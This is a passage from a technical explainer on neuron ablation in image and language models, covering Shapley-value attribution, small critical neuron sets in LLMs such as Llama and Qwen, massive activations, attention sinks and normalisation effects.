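Twenty units in this layer are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

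But the 20 units are sufficient only in a limited sense, because the other 12 convolutional layers were intact and telling one class from the rest is much easier than choosing among 365. The last column shows that the whole task depends heavily on the other 492 units. Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, so an average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Importance can therefore be concentrated in a few units for every class and still be spread across the layer as a whole.

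The results of similar experiments on language models also depend on which task defines V. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found neurons that respond to tasks in one domain and removed them. Removing language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on other kinds of task by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. After losing neurons for physical reasoning instead, they wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions. The 20.4% loss on language tasks is much milder than the collapse of Inception-v3.

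*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the remaining units are dispensable. In language models specialised for one task, removing the roughly 10% of neurons most selective for that task caused complete failure. Removing neurons associated with other material caused a gradual decline, and even removing 35% did not cause complete failure. Many neurons are therefore dispensable in the sense that the model still works without them, though less well. The result does not show that the most selective 10% would be enough on their own.

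### Language models that fail without a few neurons

Some language models fail after losing far fewer units than Inception-v3 did. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights and found that removing 3 to 45 neurons was enough to disrupt each one. Their method does not use Shapley values.

They measure damage by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). To find critical neurons, they add random noise to the model's input 100 times and rank neurons by how much their outputs change. They then set neurons to zero one by one, starting with the top-ranked and keeping earlier ones at zero, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. The table shows results for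 five of the models on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 1.1 |

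The paper's abstract attributes the perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model, but it occurred in Gemma-7B. The largest figures also exaggerate the differences between models. Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A higher perplexity means the model is confidently wrong, which is hardly a greater loss of ability than guessing. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct stays below that level, yet it too produces only garbled characters and scores zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues used.

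The result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is much weaker. Its perplexity barely passes the tenfold threshold, and with a hundredfold threshold the search found no critical set among the top 1,000 neurons. Whether every language model has a tiny critical set therefore depends partly on how much damage counts as failure.

Most of the critical neurons are in the down projections of the first and last few layers. Each layer of these models has a feed-forward block that expands its input into a longer list of numbers, which the down projection then shrinks. The model adds the down projection's outputs to the hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. In three smaller models, removing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons from the expanding part of the block raised perplexity to no more than about 500.

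As in Inception-v3, these neurons are necessary but not sufficient. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which reports similar "keystone neurons", also removed random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's scores on four benchmarks all fell to zero once nearly 10% of its neurons had been removed. That is about the same share as in Inception-v3, although the two networks have very different designs.

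Models that combine images and text can fail in the same way. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, compared two such models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion weights. They asked the models to describe photographs of ten kinds of objects and removed neurons until the descriptions became meaningless.

| Part of the feed-forward block | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
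|---|---|---|
| Gate projection (expands the input) | 5 neurons | 1,200 to 10,600 |
| Down projection | 4 neurons | 1,000 to 14,400 |

Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons differently in the two models, so the gap may not reflect a large difference in robustness. They used the size of each neuron's activation for LLaVA, but multiplied that size by the gradient of the model's error for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP might also fail after losing four or five neurons if a different ranking were used to choose them.

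The claim that 1,200 neurons are an extremely small fraction of InstructBLIP is based on dividing the number of neurons by the number of weights. The language model's 32 down projections have 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 in total. The 14,400 neurons needed for photographs of trains are 11% of those outputs, which is too many to call a tiny critical set.

Removing 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes images, made the model's descriptions stop matching the photographs but raised perplexity at most fourfold. The small critical set is therefore in the language part of the model.

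### Four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B

Qin and colleagues also removed every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they number 0 to 3. They do not calculate Shapley values, but their results contain everything needed to do so. Let the damage from a removal be

damage = log₁₀(perplexity after / perplexity before)

so that a tenfold rise counts as 1. Perplexity starts at 17.92 in this test. Removing one neuron raises it to between 18.12 and 18.48, which is damage of 0.005 to 0.013. Even removing three raises it to at most 24.85, or damage of 0.14. Removing all four raises it to 1.59 million, or damage of 4.95.

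In this small game the four neurons are the players, and all other neurons keep working. Over the 24 possible removal orders, neuron 0 comes first, second, third and last equally often. It adds 0.013 when it comes first and, on average, 0.028 when it comes second and 0.099 when it comes third. When it comes last, it adds 4.844. Its Shapley value is therefore

(0.013 + 0.028 + 0.099 + 4.844) / 4 = 1.246

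The same calculation gives the other three values.

| Neuron | Damage when removed alone | Damage added when removed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 4.84 | 1.246 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 4.83 | 1.238 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 4.82 | 1.237 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 4.80 | 1.226 |

The Shapley values add up to 4.95, the damage from removing all four neurons. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.04, so they miss more than 99% of that damage. They also make neuron 0 look nearly three times as important as neuron 3, although keeping any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse.

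In the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, leave-one-out is even more misleading. Removing neuron 3 alone lowers perplexity slightly, from 13.47 to 13.44, so the neuron's leave-one-out score marks it as harmful. Yet its Shapley value among the four critical neurons is 1.12, higher than the 1.05 of neuron 0, which has the highest leave-one-out score.

### Why random orders would rarely find them

The calculation for Llama-3.2-1B starts with four neurons that Qin and colleagues had already found. TMAB-Shapley would have to find them among all the model's neurons by sampling random removal orders, and it would seldom succeed, according to a rough estimate that again does not come from Qin and colleagues.

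Suppose the model fails after losing a random fraction q of its neurons. A removal order can show the joint effect of the four neurons only if all four are removed before that point. Each has a probability of about q of being removed that early, so the probability for all four is about q⁴. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q = 0.1, so this happens in about one order in 10,000.

The main run on Inception-v3 used 3,000 orders, so it would have only a 26% chance of including even one that reveals the four neurons. Such an order would give almost all of the credit to whichever of the four came last, so each neuron would get a large credit about once in 40,000 orders.

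The four neurons' exact Shapley values would still be far above average. A credit of about 4.8 once in 40,000 orders averages 0.00012. Qin and colleagues count about 62 million neurons in the model, so if failure means total damage of about 5, an average neuron's value is less than 0.0000001. But sampling would usually capture only the four neurons' small separate effects. A bandit rule based on those samples could stop measuring them long before it sampled an order that showed their combined effect.

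The same estimate gives q² for a pair of units that back each other up. With q = 0.1, that is one order in 100, or about 30 orders in a run of 3,000. Neuron Shapley is good at finding units that matter alone or in pairs, but it quickly gets worse at finding larger groups. The top 30 filters of Inception-v3 probably matter alone or in pairs, and the network may also have larger groups of mutually redundant filters that the search missed.

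Qin and colleagues avoid this problem because they can rank neurons without removing them in combination. But they rank neurons by the absolute change in their outputs, which can be large for a neuron with very large outputs even if the relative change is small. Their search may therefore favour neurons with extreme activations, which could be critical for a different reason from an image filter that detects stripes.

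### Lost information or lost scale

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes activations that are far larger than the others and vary little between inputs. In two models, the researchers replaced these activations with a constant at the layer where they first appear.

| Replacement | Perplexity of the two models | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinite; 5,729 | 36.75%; 37.50% |
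| Their mean | 5.47; 4.88 | 68.94%; 71.92% |

An activation that is always nearly the same carries almost no information about the input, but the models need it as a constant, much like the fixed number that a filter adds to its result. It would therefore seem critical if it were set to zero but dispensable if it were replaced with its mean, and its Shapley value would differ in the same way.

The mean has to be taken at the positions where these activations appear, which are few and often include the first token. If an output is 1,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and close to zero at the rest, its mean over all positions is about 1, so replacing the output with that mean would remove the large value almost as completely as replacing it with zero.

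A large constant can matter to the rest of the network because of normalisation. Before each block, models such as Llama divide the hidden state by its typical size, the square root of the average squared value. Suppose that a hidden state has 4,096 values, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1. Its typical size is 15.7, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary values to 0.064. If the large value is set to zero, the typical size falls to 1 and the ordinary values stay at 1, almost 16 times their usual size after normalisation. Setting one output to zero can therefore change every other number that the next block receives.

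The scaling test by Qin and colleagues supports this explanation, although they ran it to show that setting the neurons to zero does the most damage. They multiplied the critical neurons' outputs by different factors and measured perplexity.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
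| 0 (removed) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing an output's sign does far less damage than setting it to zero, even though it moves the output twice as far from its correct value. Reversal leaves the output's size unchanged. If the model mainly needed the information in these outputs, we would expect reversal to be at least as harmful as zeroing. Perplexity still rises after reversal, so the sign matters too, but the size seems to matter much more.

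Qin and colleagues reject the idea that their critical neurons are merely outliers in scale. They found nearly identical results with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. This rules out rounding errors and overflow, but not a change in the typical size of the hidden state, which would have the same effect at any precision. They also report that ΔRMSNorm, the change in normalisation after removal, was exactly zero when averaged across layers. That is surprising, because removing outputs from the hidden state should change its size at least a little. They may have measured something that stays fixed, such as the stored weights of the normalisation step.

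In another test they removed the model's normalisation steps one at a time, and the model still failed. But the other normalisation steps were still working each time, and no results are reported for removing each step with the critical neurons intact. Their best evidence that activation size alone doesn't explain the failure is that ranking neurons by activation did not find the critical sets, even with 1,000 neurons removed. But a ranking that averages over a whole text could miss neurons that are extreme at only one or two positions.

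Two other tests are less informative than they seem. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found that replacing keystone neurons with something other than zero also caused complete collapse. If the replacement values were typical of ordinary neurons' activity, they would have removed an extreme value just as zero does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared setting units to zero with setting them to a mean, and the damage from the two was almost perfectly correlated in five of seven language models. But it used a single mean over all units and layers, which was close to zero in those five models, so the two replacements were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where the means were often further from zero, the correlation fell to 0.54.

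Large values can also come from a single weight. According to Qin and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found individual weights in down projections, called "super weights", that can have a catastrophic effect on a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in two versions of OLMo, a fully open language model. In two other models, setting the largest weights to zero had no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because you can't tell from a weight's size whether it produces an extreme activation.

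The extreme activations appear to help produce attention sinks. An attention sink is a token that receives most of the attention from many attention heads, even if it has little meaning. It is typically the first token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a few experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B made its attention sinks disappear. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), removing three of the model's 6,144 experts is enough to cause a catastrophic loss of performance. Importance is much more concentrated in this model than in Mixtral, where Dixit and colleagues removed 40 of 256 experts to bring accuracy to zero.

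A capable model with a different design may not need to concentrate so much importance in a few units. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes Softpick, a change to how attention scores are calculated that eliminates both the sinks and the massive activations without reducing what the model can represent. If so, these units are critical because the rest of the model has learned to rely on the constant they provide.

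Scale is a less likely explanation for the collapse of Inception-v3, because Ghorbani and Zou report replacing each removed filter's output with its mean, which should preserve a constant that later layers rely on. But in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using the mean did significantly more damage than using zero. Removing the top 30 filters again, once with each constant, would show how much of the collapse depends on that choice.
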